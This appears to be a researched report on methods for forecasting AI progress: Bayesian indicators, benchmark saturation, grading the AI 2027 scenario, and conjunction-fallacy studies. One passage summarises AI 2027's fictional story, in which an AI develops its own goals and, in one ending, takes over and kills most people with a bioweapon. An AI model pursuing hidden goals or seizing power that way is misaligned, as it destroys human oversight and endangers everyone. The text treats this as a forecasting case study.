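Suppose she starts with the economists' average probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. Her indicator is the month of AI-directed laboratory work, and she thinks it has a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027 if progress is slow, 40% if moderate and 80% if rapid. These three figures are invented.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
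|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 100% |
| Chance of the indicator | 10% | 40% | 80% | |
| The two multiplied | 3.86% | 18.96% | 11.20% | 34.02% |
| New probability if it happens | 11.3% | 55.7% | 32.9% | 100% |
| New probability if it doesn't | 52.7% | 43.1% | 4.2% | 100% |

The indicator has a 34.02% chance overall. If it happens, she divides each product by that total, so rapid progress gets 11.20/34.02 = 32.9%. Although the indicator is twice as likely under rapid progress as under moderate progress, moderate remains the most likely scenario because its initial probability was much higher.

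If the laboratory work doesn't happen, the probability of rapid progress falls to 4.2%. Weighting the two possible results by their chances gives 14.0% again, so she shouldn't expect the indicator to raise her probability on average. If she does, she should raise her probability now.

She can also make a smaller revision before the question resolves. Suppose that news from several laboratories raises the crowd's forecast for the indicator from 34% to 60%. If the news matters only because it makes the indicator more likely, her new probability of rapid progress is:

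0.60 × 32.9% + 0.40 × 4.2% = 21.4%

A forecaster can use crowd forecasts to update her scenario probabilities while the questions are still open. She should write down the chance of a given result under each scenario, such as 10%, 40% and 80%, before she knows the result, because afterwards she could easily decide that it was to be expected in her favourite scenario.

### Counting the same evidence twice

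Suppose a journal then publishes the results of that month of laboratory work. The forecaster had listed publication as a separate indicator, also with chances of 10%, 40% and 80%. If she applies Bayes' rule again, starting from 11.3%, 55.7% and 32.9%, the probability of rapid progress rises to 53%, making it the most likely scenario. But if publication was certain once the work had succeeded, it added no new evidence, and she should have stayed at 32.9%.

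To avoid this error, she has to estimate how likely the new indicator is in each scenario given the indicators that have already happened, as the chain rule requires. Once the work has succeeded, the chance of publication is 100% in all three scenarios, so publication doesn't change their relative probabilities.

Most indicators overlap only partly. For example, another company's AI might direct a month of work in a biology laboratory. Given the earlier success, she might put the chance of this at 70% if progress is slow, 80% if it is moderate and 90% if it is rapid. If it happens, she should raise her probability of rapid progress from 32.9% to about 36%.

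Forecasters can make the same mistake with a single indicator. The forecaster who moved to 21.4% because of news about the laboratories had already counted part of the evidence. When the work succeeds, she should move to 32.9%. If she instead applies the full update to her revised probabilities, she gets about 43%.

Foretell limited double counting by averaging the metrics within each predictor. Its measure of US–China tensions averaged trade (0.9), Chinese visas (1.1), unfavourable public opinion (0.5) and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace (0) to get 0.6, so tensions counted once instead of four times. Page and colleagues noted that giving trade half the weight and airspace a tenth would raise the figure to 0.8. Averaging can be too cautious, because four measures that agree for unrelated reasons are stronger evidence than one. A forecaster with only a few indicators should choose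 ones with different causes and estimate the conditional probabilities directly.

### Which indicators are worth a question

The table below compares the laboratory indicator with two other invented indicators for the end of 2027: an AI system sets a new record on some well-known benchmark, and a robot that can fix plumbing in unfamiliar homes goes on sale.

| | Laboratory | New record | Plumbing robot |
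|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if slow | 10% | 85% | 0.1% |
| Chance if moderate | 40% | 95% | 1% |
| Chance if rapid | 80% | 99% | 20% |
| Overall chance | 34% | 92% | 3% |
| Rapid progress if it happens | 32.9% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Rapid progress if it doesn't | 4.2% | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| Expected improvement in logarithmic score | 0.127 | 0.021 | 0.046 |

The plumbing robot would be by far the strongest evidence of rapid progress, but it will probably not appear by 2027 even if progress is rapid. The new record is so likely in every scenario that it would hardly change her probabilities. The laboratory indicator improves her expected score the most, because its probability differs widely between scenarios and either result would be informative.

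A forecast with a better score doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. Suppose a ministry can spend $25 million on preparations that would prevent $100 million of damage if progress is rapid, and would achieve nothing otherwise. It should prepare only if the probability of rapid progress is above 25%. At 14%, it should wait, because the expected loss of $14 million is less than the $25 million it would spend on preparing.

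If the ministry can wait for the laboratory result, it will prepare if the work succeeds and do nothing if it fails. Its expected cost falls to:

0.34 × $25 million + 0.66 × $4.2 million = $11.3 million

The information is therefore worth about $2.7 million. Knowing whether the plumbing robot appears is worth about $2 million, because the robot would justify preparing in the few cases where it appears. Knowing whether a new record is set is worth nothing, because neither result would raise the probability above 25%.

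These values also depend on when the questions resolve. If the preparations take two years and must be finished by the end of 2030, a result in December 2029 comes too late. Earlier results usually distinguish the scenarios less clearly, so organisers could ask the same question for several dates and treat the answers as overlapping evidence.

### When a benchmark stops measuring progress

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest two events that should make planners reconsider any assumption that advanced AI is far away. In one, AI completes software projects that last several weeks without human help. In the other, AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

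Either event would be strong evidence against slow progress, but both are hard to verify. METR's tests of software work are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, far short of several weeks. "Substantially automates" would fail the clairvoyance test unless someone defined it, and AI companies hold most of the relevant data. Sarma and colleagues warn that competition and concern about regulation may make companies unwilling to share it.

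Benchmarks are easier to check, but according to Sarma and colleagues the leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. If a forecaster in 2025 had chosen a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier by the end of 2027 as an indicator, GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% in September 2026 would have settled the question more than a year early. But that score leaves almost no room for improvement, so the benchmark can't provide another indicator for 2028. Success in mathematics is also weak evidence about robots.

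Epoch also corrected the problems before that deadline, so the forecaster would have needed a rule like FRI's for which version counts.

Saturation causes a less obvious problem when it is more likely in some scenarios than in others. Suppose an indicator asks whether METR will measure a task length of at least 40 hours by the end of 2027, and the chances that AI is good enough are again 10%, 40% and 80%. However, there is also a chance that METR's tests won't be able to measure the best systems by then: 10% if progress is slow, 20% if it is moderate and 50% if it is rapid. If such failures are otherwise unrelated to whether AI reaches 40 hours, the possible results are:

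| Result | Overall chance | Rapid progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| METR measures 40 hours or more | 24% | 23.1% |
| METR measures less than 40 hours | 55% | 2.5% |
| The tests can't measure the best systems | 20% | 34.4% |

With these numbers, a failure of the tests is stronger evidence of rapid progress than a measured success. If the organisers resolved the question as "no" whenever the tests failed, a "no" would leave the probability of rapid progress at 11.1%, and forecasters would lose most of the information. The organisers should record "the tests can't measure this" as a separate result and also ask forecasters for its probability in each scenario.

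Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month, private test sets, and several imperfect measures instead of a single definitive one. New questions make it harder for AI systems to learn the answers in training, but a change in difficulty could be mistaken for a change in ability. Organisers could run the old and new versions side by side for a while to measure the difference. Using several measures protects against the failure of any one, but three programming tests would still provide little evidence about other abilities.

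## Grading a detailed narrative: AI 2027

Early indicators can also show whether events are following a single story. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell one story with dated events and two endings, and give neither ending a probability. Most of the authors work at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up its own research. By early 2027 this AI has almost automated programming, and China steals it. Each AI then helps build a better one, and within about a year the AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. Researchers find signs that it has goals of its own, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending they continue, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In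 the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design, which works.

### How the authors wrote it

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, described how the team wrote the scenario. He wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and more than 100 people gave feedback.

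About 25 tabletop exercises also informed the story. In each, 8 to 14 people spend four hours simulating the development of AGI. They start from the story's April 2027, which the AI Futures Project's *About Us* calls the last period "that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". In some exercises, governments leave the leading company in charge. In others, China invades Taiwan, and a few have ended in world war. A count of the endings would have given rough probabilities, though only for futures that the players found believable.

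AI 2027 has supporting forecasts of computing power, AI's goals, the date when AI automates programming, and the speed of the "takeoff" from there to superintelligence. Only the forecasts of computing power and AI's goals went directly into the story. The timelines and takeoff models came later, and Lifland told AXRP that moving the takeoff by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff model influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise these two models are mainly explanations of the authors' reasoning.

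The timelines model extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete to the level that full automation of programming would require. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. He considers the method's two biggest weaknesses to be the shape of this curve, for which there is little evidence, and the required task length, about which people disagree wildly.

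Writers of a story like this can't just choose the most likely event at every step. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%, but a writer who chose the most likely outcome for each month would include none. Lifland and his coauthors therefore tried to get the main points right and filled in details that they considered individually unlikely. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the goals the AI has in the story.

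The AI 2027 team wrote the slowdown ending second, partly to show what success might look like and partly because a single ending might have made them seem too confident. They first tried to write one in which a longer pause gave researchers enough time to make AI safe, but couldn't make the geopolitics believable. In the published ending, a few months are enough.

### The date in the story and the authors' forecasts

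In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their *mode*, or most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The title is easy to mistake for their central forecast. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team started writing, but it had moved later by publication. Lifland's median was around 2031. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

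The mode can come well before the median because the possible arrival dates start at the present and extend decades into the future. In August 2026, Lifland forecast when AI companies would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. He gave a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The half of his probability that falls after January 2030 is spread over many decades, so no single year in it gets much.

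The medians have moved in both directions. When the story came out, Lifland's median for superhuman coders was 2030. The table shows later medians for the automated coder, a similar but somewhat weaker milestone.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

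*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. METR's task lengths were growing faster than the authors had assumed, and Kokotajlo now thought they were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the threshold for an automated coder, from a task length of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

### Turning events into a pace

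In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the result as a *pace*, where 100% means that reality is keeping up with the story and 50% means that it is moving half as fast. The grading had four main steps:

1. The authors collected 15 numerical predictions, including benchmark scores, revenue and computing power.
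2. They compared each with what happened and estimated a pace.
3. They averaged the paces within each category, then across categories.
4. They stretched the rest of the story's timeline to match.

OpenAI's valuation illustrates the second step. It was $300 billion when the story came out on 3 April 2025. The leading company in the story reaches $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. Counting from 3 April, that is 59 to 88 days in the story and 181 to 211 days in reality. The valuation therefore grew at between 28% and 49% of the predicted pace, depending on the days chosen in June and October. Lifland later gave the graders' figure as 44%.

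OpenAI's revenue did better, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Lifland said revenue and valuation averaged 80%, so revenue must have scored about 116% if this was a simple average.

The weakest benchmark result was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, or 19%. By the end of the year the score was 81%. That was 69% of the predicted gain in about three times as long, or 23% of the predicted pace.

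For METR's task lengths, the measured pace depended on which prediction the graders used. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the graph published with the story, but that graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the AI 2027 model that matched the story's dates.

Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, which the authors summarised as roughly 65%. If they had averaged the 15 predictions directly, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors gave it less weight because they are much less sure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing, which is a sensible reason. But the choice matters, because in the story the takeoff ends 33 months after publication, and dividing 33 by the pace gives very different dates:

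| Method of averaging | Pace | End of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | End of 2029 |
| By category, headline figure | 65% | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of 15 predictions | 75% | Late 2028 |
| Median of 15 predictions | 84% | Mid-2028 |

The authors also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. After adjusting for this, they estimated that the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 at the 65% pace.

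For claims without numbers, the authors wrote a short verdict on each passage. They judged most predictions to be on schedule, including one that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them. They also recorded misses. For example, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind in the story, but the authors estimated the real gap between the leading American companies at zero to two months.

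These verdicts are harder to trust than the numbers because the authors graded themselves without criteria fixed in advance. They acknowledged that some passages were already true at publication. Others were vague. One reader objected that the claim that companies would update models "frequently" never defined the word, and without a definition the claim fails the clairvoyance test.

An outside tally, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), found in April 2026 that 27 of 53 predictions (51%) were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, and the other 22 were "emerging" or not yet testable. Leaving out these 22 would raise the success rate to 87%.

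### From 65% to five months ahead

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the story again in August 2026 and put progress at 70–90% of the story's pace, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. At 75%, the figure Kokotajlo used, companies would reach the automated coder in mid-2027. At 60%, they would reach it in early 2028.

Some of the increase may have come from removing old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and their poor result on SWE-bench. Removing them makes sense for measuring current speed, but it means the 65% and 70–90% figures are based on different sets of predictions. The largest numerical miss was now a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, and they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey. They also considered the story's mid-2026 chapter a miss, because China had apparently not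 merged its AI projects into one national effort.

The most disputed metric is *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. The story's takeoff depends on it. The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and noted that its pace was only 17% in the February grading. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was low mostly because they had overestimated uplift in early 2025, the starting point. They had written the story before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

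An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the authors thought uplift was 1.3 at publication and expected it to reach 1.6 by the end of the year, but it reached only 1.35. It gained 0.05 of the expected 0.3, or 17%. If they later decide that uplift was really 1.1 at publication, it gained 0.25, or 83% of the expected 0.3. AI would then be improving almost as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting level, and a single pace figure can't express both facts.

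On 5 November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate. The researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. AI 2027 reaches that level five months later, 24 months after its publication. November 2026 is 19 months after publication, so on this measure events are moving at about 24/19, or 126%, of the scenario's pace.

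The 1.7 figure is consistent with taking 80% of one doubling, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Applying the same formula to METR's full range gives 1.2 to 2.4, and at the low end reality would probably be behind the scenario. The comparison also covers only one metric, unlike the earlier averages. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

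The result also surprised the authors. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company that reaches this milestone would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

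Others are less sure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark results exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the story projects. METR's estimate and Naam's analysis measure different things at different companies, so both could be right.

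### What a pace leaves out

Pace isn't a proper score, because it doesn't account for the authors' confidence. Someone who gave the story a 5% chance and someone who gave it 90% would receive the same 65%. Averaging also lets errors cancel, so one metric at 50% and another at 150% would together look like a perfect forecast. Averaging each metric's distance from 100% would prevent this. The authors' dated probabilities, such as Lifland's 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027, are a better test of their judgement because they can be given a Brier or logarithmic score.

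A pace below 100% doesn't show that an author expected AI to advance too quickly. Slowing the story to 65% of its original pace puts superintelligence in mid-2029, or mid-2030 after the authors' adjustment. Both dates are earlier than 2031, Lifland's median for AGI when the story came out.

The number of successes can also be misleading because the predictions are not independent. Investors value AI companies partly by their revenue, and the companies spend much of what they raise on computing. One investment boom could therefore make many of the 15 predictions come true, including most of the seven about computing.

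Accurate benchmark predictions may not favour the authors over their critics either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect similar benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, which expects advanced AI later than he does.

The same problem affects the story's later chapters. A reader of Second Thoughts complained that AI 2027 is "really two stories", with ordinary progress until early 2027 followed by a huge leap. If AI would improve about as fast until 2026 whether or not a leap was coming, then by Bayes' rule, accurate predictions for those years shouldn't change the probability of the leap. In reply to a similar argument, Lifland said that some evidence would distinguish the two views before AGI arrives, though it would need careful interpretation.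 METR's estimate is evidence of this kind, because AI is more likely to greatly speed up AI research if a takeoff is coming.

Which of the two endings happens depends on whether the AI shares its makers' goals, and no metric yet provides evidence about that. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

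Stretching the whole timeline by one factor is risky too. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) estimated that two early benchmark milestones might take six months instead of three. Doubling the rest of the timeline would then move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029, a calculation the post called highly speculative. In the story, progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, so a three-month delay at the start needn't become a two-year delay at the end. The final delay could also be much longer if AI speeds up research only weakly.

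### FutureSearch's outside forecast

The forecasting company FutureSearch studied the models behind AI 2027 before publication. It expected superhuman coders to arrive in 2032, delayed by research bottlenecks, commercial distractions at AI companies and government intervention. AI 2027 included this forecast beside its own, so readers could see that people who had studied the same models disagreed by years.

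A year later, one of FutureSearch's forecasters moved the date to 2031 in *AI 2027 Update* (2026) and listed events that resembled the story. In the story, an AI trained to write code also becomes a good hacker. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model, while in the story OpenBrain keeps a dangerous model to itself.

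The political parallels are looser. In the story, the Defense Department gradually signs more contracts with OpenBrain, and the company later sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic, then declared the company a supply-chain risk because it limited how its AI could be used, and a judge blocked that decision. A generous reader could count this as a success because politics turned against AI safety, while a strict one could count it as a failure because the government broke with a leading company instead of drawing closer to it. The FutureSearch forecaster admitted that it is hard to measure how many of a story's details were right, or how close they came.

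### The argument over telling one story

Critics of detailed narratives object that a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. By the conjunction rule, AI 2027 as written can't be more likely than its least likely detail, and Lifland gave one of those details a 10–20% chance. If five other details each had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of all six would be about 0.3–0.6%.

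This is a good reason not to expect the exact story, but many of its details could change without affecting the outcome. Lifland thinks that once misaligned AI runs everything, human defeat is "overdetermined", so the bioweapon is only one possible method. Other steps are essential. If automating AI research doesn't lead to rapid improvement, or if the resulting AI reliably does what people want, the race ending doesn't happen. AI 2027 would be easier to assess if it marked the essential steps and gave a probability for each, conditional on the earlier ones.

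AI 2027 defends its detail as a way to find questions that a summary would hide. The best example is the writers' failed attempts at a safer slowdown ending. They had to specify what the US and China would do during a long pause, and they couldn't make it believable. Someone who wrote only that "governments slow AI down until it is safe" could have missed the difficulty. But the writers' failure to find a believable path is weak evidence that none exists.

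Kokotajlo and colleagues also argue that concrete predictions let people evaluate years later who was right. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, correctly predicted American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Some of its dates were wrong, though not always in the same direction as in AI 2027. Astral Codex Ten notes that it predicted the export restrictions for mid-2024 and an AI victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy for 2025, but the restrictions came in late 2022 and the Diplomacy victory came the same year.

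To encourage disagreement, the AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $100 for finding an error. One adviser, David Abecassis, wrote an alternative branch. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic made competing predictions, including that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. That contradicts the scenario, but METR's report shows why the prediction may be hard to grade. Someone could already argue that AI which nearly doubles the speed of AI research is meaningfully improving itself, and others could object that humans still direct the work.

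The AI Futures Project published its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It presents "Plan A", in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The authors describe it as a recommendation, so comparing its dates with events would show whether governments followed the advice, not how well the authors forecast. *AI 2040* does contain one conditional prediction, that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, but nobody will be able to check it if governments do act. The authors haven't decided whether to write another scenario on this scale.

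## How scenario forecasts compare with single-variable forecasts

A detailed story can remind forecasters of causes they would otherwise overlook, but it can also make an outcome seem more likely than it is. Forecasters may therefore give the same outcome a different probability when it is part of a scenario than when they are asked about it alone.

### Adding a cause to the question

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that both this and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen. By the conjunction rule, the combination can't be more likely than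 the suspension alone, but the second group gave it more than three times the probability.

The table shows this result and two similar ones. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Event alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
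| US oil consumption falls 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The second group may also have had a good reason for its higher estimate. If the first group hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland, 0.14% was too low and the longer question was a useful reminder. The two averages are inconsistent, but they don't show which was further from the truth. Asking a third group to estimate the invasion and the suspension separately would have given it the same reminder without the combined question.

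This defence is weaker when the same person judges both events. In one test, 147 students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. Expertise didn't help much. When physicians ranked the symptoms that a patient was likely to have, an average of 91% ranked a combination of a common and a rare symptom as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

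Respondents might have misread the question. A student who sees "over 55 and has had a heart attack" may estimate how many men over 55 have had one. This is a conditional probability, and it can exceed the overall rate. To check this, Tversky and Kahneman asked 55 other students the conditional question, and their average answer was 59%. The students who had made the error gave the combination an average of only 45%, so they can't all have been answering the conditional question. Some may have been, though, and Tversky and Kahneman think the conditional probability can raise people's estimates even when they understand the question. In Istanbul, a purely conditional reading is unlikely, since 0.47% would be a strangely low chance of a diplomatic break after an invasion.

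The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that "probable" can also mean "plausible", and a story with a cause may well be more plausible than one without. Another of the 1983 tests didn't use the word "probable". Students could win $25 if a sequence of colours they chose appeared during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with a green added at the front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on it.

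### Question formats that reduce the error

Small changes to the health survey question made a large difference:

| Format | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Two percentages | 65% |
| The same, but first asking what percentage are over 55 | 31% |
| "How many of the 100 participants" instead of percentages | 25% |
| Both changes | 11% |

An organiser could adapt this by asking forecasters to imagine 100 possible versions of 2030. They would first estimate how many have AI running laboratories and how many have robots doing housework, and only then how many have both.

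This might not work as well for AI, because men in a survey are easier to count than imaginary futures. Tversky and Kahneman also had much less success reducing the error when the question included a vivid description. Their best-known example describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. When the second option was changed to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of another group still made the error. FRI's scenarios resemble the Linda question more than the health survey because they include vivid details such as prizewinning novels and robot plumbers.

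FRI's "best match" rule gives its respondents some protection, but a reader who judges the probability of a single narrative has none.

### Splitting one future into several

Tetlock found a related problem in scenario exercises. When experts split possible futures into more detailed ones, their probabilities added up to more than 100%, although only one of the futures could happen.

An invented example shows how this can affect an AI forecast. A forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI progress stalls, 50% that it continues and 20% that it accelerates. An interviewer then asks her for the probability of four different kinds of stall:

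- **Chips:** shortages cause the stall. Probability: 12%.
- **Investment:** investors lose patience. Probability: 12%.
- **Research:** researchers run out of good ideas. Probability: 10%.
- **Regulation:** governments restrict development. Probability: 8%.

Each figure seems reasonable, but they add up to 42%, which brings the total for all futures to 112%. If the interviewer scales everything back to 100%, the probability of a stall rises from 30% to 37.5%. She has learned nothing new about AI, although the list may have reminded her of dangers she had neglected.

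FRI requires the probabilities to add up to 100%, which prevents an impossible total but not this shift. A better safeguard is to ask some respondents about the broad futures and others about the detailed ones, then compare the totals. In the US intelligence forecasting tournament, one kind of training taught forecasters to imagine more futures and to avoid totals above 100%.

Leaving possibilities out can cause the opposite error. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps and underestimate an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Stagnation in AI is an outcome of the second kind, so a survey that describes progress at length without listing what could stop it may lead respondents to underestimate the probability of stagnation.

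### Two kinds of forecast from one panel

Murphy and colleagues collected both kinds of forecast from LEAP's experts in 2025. The table gives some of the median single-variable forecasts.

| Outcome | Starting level | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US electricity that AI uses | 1% | 7% |
| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists | 4.1% | 18% |
| Global private investment in AI | $130 billion | $260 billion |

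The average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose the slow scenario in 2030, 49% the moderate one and 23% the rapid one.

The electricity and investment forecasts are compatible, though neither gives much support to the other. AI's share of electricity would rise sevenfold, while investment would only double between 2024 and 2030, or grow about 12% a year. But the investment series, from Our World in Data, may leave out data centres, chips, companies' internal research and spending by publicly traded companies. Together, these could account for most of the spending behind the extra electricity use.

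The forecast for work hours can be compared with the scenario answers by borrowing the economists' forecasts for each scenario, which were 8.0%, 12.9% and 24.2%. Treating LEAP's vote shares as if they were probabilities gives:

0.28 × 8.0% + 0.49 × 12.9% + 0.23 × 24.2% = 14.1%

LEAP's experts said 18%. They may expect more AI use in every scenario than the economists do, or they may expect faster progress than their vote shares suggest. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the same experts to forecast work hours within each scenario.

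Single-variable questions have wording problems too. Survey respondents read that generative AI assisted 2% of work hours, a figure from an early version of a working paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. The forecast of 18% is nine times the level that respondents saw, but only about four times the revised one. Respondents who made their forecasts by multiplying the current level might have answered differently if they had seen the later figure.

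Matching numbers can also be misleading. Among LEAP's experts, 23% gave a median forecast of at least 90% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, which Murphy and colleagues count as saturation. On average, the experts also predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. The first number is the share of experts who hold a certain view, while the second is an average prediction of how people will vote, so the match doesn't show that the same 23% of experts expect both.

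### Testing the 2026 forecasts against each other

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about METR's measurements of task length, this time at 80% success instead of 50%. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Respondents forecast the best result at the end of 2026 and the year AI would reach 8 hours.

The first forecast implies a growth rate, and extending it gives the date when AI would reach 8 hours. For experts, going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every 7 months. At that rate, AI would reach 8 hours about 1.2 doublings, or just under 9 months, after December.

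| | Experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Implied doubling time | 7.1 months | 6.9 months | 8.4 months |
| 8 hours if growth continues at that rate | September 2027 | September 2027 | December 2027 |
| Forecast for 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' two answers are fairly consistent. The experts' answers imply a marked slowdown after 2026, and the public's imply that progress will almost stop. A forecaster may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, and the median for each question may come from a different person, so these answers aren't necessarily mistaken. But many people probably answered the two questions separately. It seems unlikely that most of the public held a considered view that AI would double its task length in eight months and then take a decade for the next 1.4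 doublings.

Comparing the forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the scenario answers is more difficult. FRI's headline is that the median expert expects AGI by 2050, but that year assumes that AGI arrives before 2100 at all. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, so the unconditional probabilities are lower:

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
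| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the unconditional probability doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it multiplies the medians of two different questions.)

Two months earlier, the median LEAP expert had given the rapid scenario 20%. If every rapid world contained AGI, experts would be giving AGI about a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and still only 20% by 2039. That would leave almost no chance of AGI arriving for the first time in the nine years between, which few of them can have meant. Some experts probably think that 2030 could match the rapid scenario best without AGI, and the definitions allow this:

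| | Rapid scenario | AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | Fits the rapid description better than the other two | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks |
| Physical work | Robots do housework and plumbing | Not required |
| Cost of running the AI | No more than a professional's salary | Up to five times the cost of human labour |
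| Availability | The system exists | The system is on sale |
| How the panel decides | Chooses one of three descriptions | More than half must agree that AGI exists |

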